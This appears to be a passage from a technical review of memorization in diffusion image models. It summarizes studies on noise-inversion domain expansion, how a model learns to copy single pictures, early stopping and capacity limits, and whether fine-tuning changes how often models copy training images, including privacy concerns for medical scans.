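Another approach leaves every weight unchanged. If the sampler adds no noise after the start, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. The sampler can also run in reverse, from a picture to the noise that would produce it. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained only on dog faces could reconstruct human faces, churches and galaxies from their noise about as accurately as it reconstructed dogs.

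The harder task is to find noise that leads to a new picture from the unfamiliar domain. Ordinary random noise gives a dog. Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 example pictures and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the sampler in reverse on every example to find its noise.
2. Fit a bell curve to these 1,000 noise patterns and draw a new pattern from it.
3. Choose a point on a curved path between the new pattern and the noise of one real example.
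4. Reject the point if its distances and angles to the other examples are unusual, which happened about 84% of the time.
5. Run the sampler forward from an accepted point.

The method depends on the noise for the new domain being distinguishable from the noise for dogs. A simple classifier could tell them apart with 97% accuracy for human faces and 100% for galaxies. When the two kinds of noise are too close together, the image drifts back towards a dog during generation. The method therefore works better when the new domain is very different from the old one, whereas fine-tuning usually works better when the domains are similar.

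The results were promising but far from good. For human faces, the FID (lower is better) was 64.5, compared with 58.7 for the best method that used training. For bedrooms, it was 62.9, compared with 63.2. The comparison is uneven because the trained methods had extra guidance from CLIP and edited existing pictures instead of making new ones. Astrophysicists rated the generated galaxies 2.88 out of 5, compared with 1.84 for the trained alternative, but gave simulated maps of radiation from dust only 1.52, compared with 1.35.

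To address the concern that generated pictures might look like the examples they started from, Zhu and colleagues showed the two side by side, but they did not measure copying. They also noted less variety when the new domain was close to the old one. The model's weights never change, so they can't memorize the new pictures. But the method has to keep the examples' noise patterns, and anyone with those patterns and the model can reconstruct the originals. A hospital using this method would have to protect the patterns as carefully as the scans. An output could also closely resemble an example if its starting point were too close to that example's noise.

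### What a model learns first from one picture

Saglietti and colleagues studied how copying develops by making a model memorize one picture at a time. They froze Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained only a small extra input, usually eight lists of 1,024 numbers, which the network processes much like a caption. They used the ordinary denoising loss and no text.

The model learned the general content well before the exact picture. After a few hundred steps of training on one portrait, different seeds produced the same person in different poses, clothes and lighting. By step 2,500, every seed reproduced the portrait itself. Each stage was timed by the step at which the outputs' distance from the portrait had completed half of its total fall. Distance in content was measured with DINOv2, and distance in exact appearance with Stable Diffusion's compressed representation.

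Exact appearance took a median of 21.4 times as many steps as content to reach this halfway point for 30 pictures that the model had generated, and 10.6 times as many for 80 real photographs. Saglietti and colleagues call the photographs out-of-distribution because the model had not generated them, and suggest that it can express their content less readily. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference, because the sets also differed in other ways, such as only the photographs including plants. Stable Diffusion also trained on many photographs, so these pictures are much more familiar to it than a medical scan would be.

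The results support stopping training early, but there is less room for error on unfamiliar pictures. If a model reached the halfway point for content at step 50, it would reach the halfway point for appearance at about step 1,070 with a ratio of 21.4, and at step 530 with a ratio of 10.6. Stopping at either step would be too late to be safe, because the model would already have learned much of the exact picture. A developer could instead generate several images from the same prompt during training and stop when different seeds begin to produce the same image.

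Stopping training early can also make what the model learns more useful. In a test with 30 faces, Saglietti and colleagues used what the model had learned from one picture of each person to identify new pictures of the same people. Accuracy was 77% after 25 training steps and 74% after 200, compared with about 3% for guessing. After 5,000 steps it had fallen to 12%, even though the model had become better at reproducing the original pictures.

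For stranger targets, there may be no good time to stop. Saglietti and colleagues tried four pictures from each of six unusual categories:

- For abstract patterns and photographs cut into shuffled pieces, the model still learned the general look well before the details.
- For inkblots, it went straight from drawing inkblots in general to drawing the particular one.
- For pictures with every other square painted red, it never learned the exact picture in the time allowed.
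- For QR codes and grids produced by simple mathematical rules, the measure of content couldn't distinguish one example from another, so the timing was unclear.

The inkblots are the most worrying case for a developer. After learning the category, the model learns nothing specific to the new picture until it learns the picture itself. Medical scans could behave the same way if they differ mostly in fine detail, but the study didn't include any scans.

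Limiting what the model can store may be easier than choosing the right moment to stop training. With one list of numbers instead of eight, the model learned the content just as quickly but did not produce an exact copy within the 5,000 training steps. In a test on one picture, a low cap on the size of the numbers prevented exact copying for 10,000 steps, while a cap about twice as high allowed it by step 1,000. This fits the results from MemControl, where restricting the changes to the model reduced copying without having to stop at a particular step.

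The eight lists contain 8,192 numbers in total, which was enough to reproduce a picture almost exactly. MemControl trained about 170,000 numbers, so at the same rate it would have room for about 20 pictures. This is only a rough guide, because the two methods store information differently, but it shows how a model could copy a few of 110,000 X-rays without being able to memorize most of them.

These experiments used one picture at a time, but a developer who fine-tunes on a whole dataset has to choose one stopping point for all of it. The model would probably start copying some pictures, especially repeated ones, before it had learned the general content of others. Saglietti and colleagues saw the same order of learning in their rank-1 LoRA experiment, but it also used only one picture, which the model had generated itself.

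### Has adaptation reduced copying?

None of these studies shows that adapting a model lowers replication on out-of-distribution inputs. Most measure whether the model copies the new images, and the fine-tuned image models copied more of them than the original model did. The number of images extracted rose from 0 to between 16 and 358 on X-rays, depending on the method, and from 105 to at least 108 on Imagenette. The remedies limit the harm from fine-tuning, and so does ambient fine-tuning of SDXL on noisy portraits.

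Fine-tuning could still make a model less likely to copy pictures from its original training data. Webster tested two fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, and they produced fewer template copies than the original, which is slight evidence for this. But they also produced more exact copies, and the prompts weren't out of distribution, because they were captions from the original training data. A test of the proposal would have to use prompts from the unfamiliar domain and count copies of both the old and the new training pictures, before and after fine-tuning.
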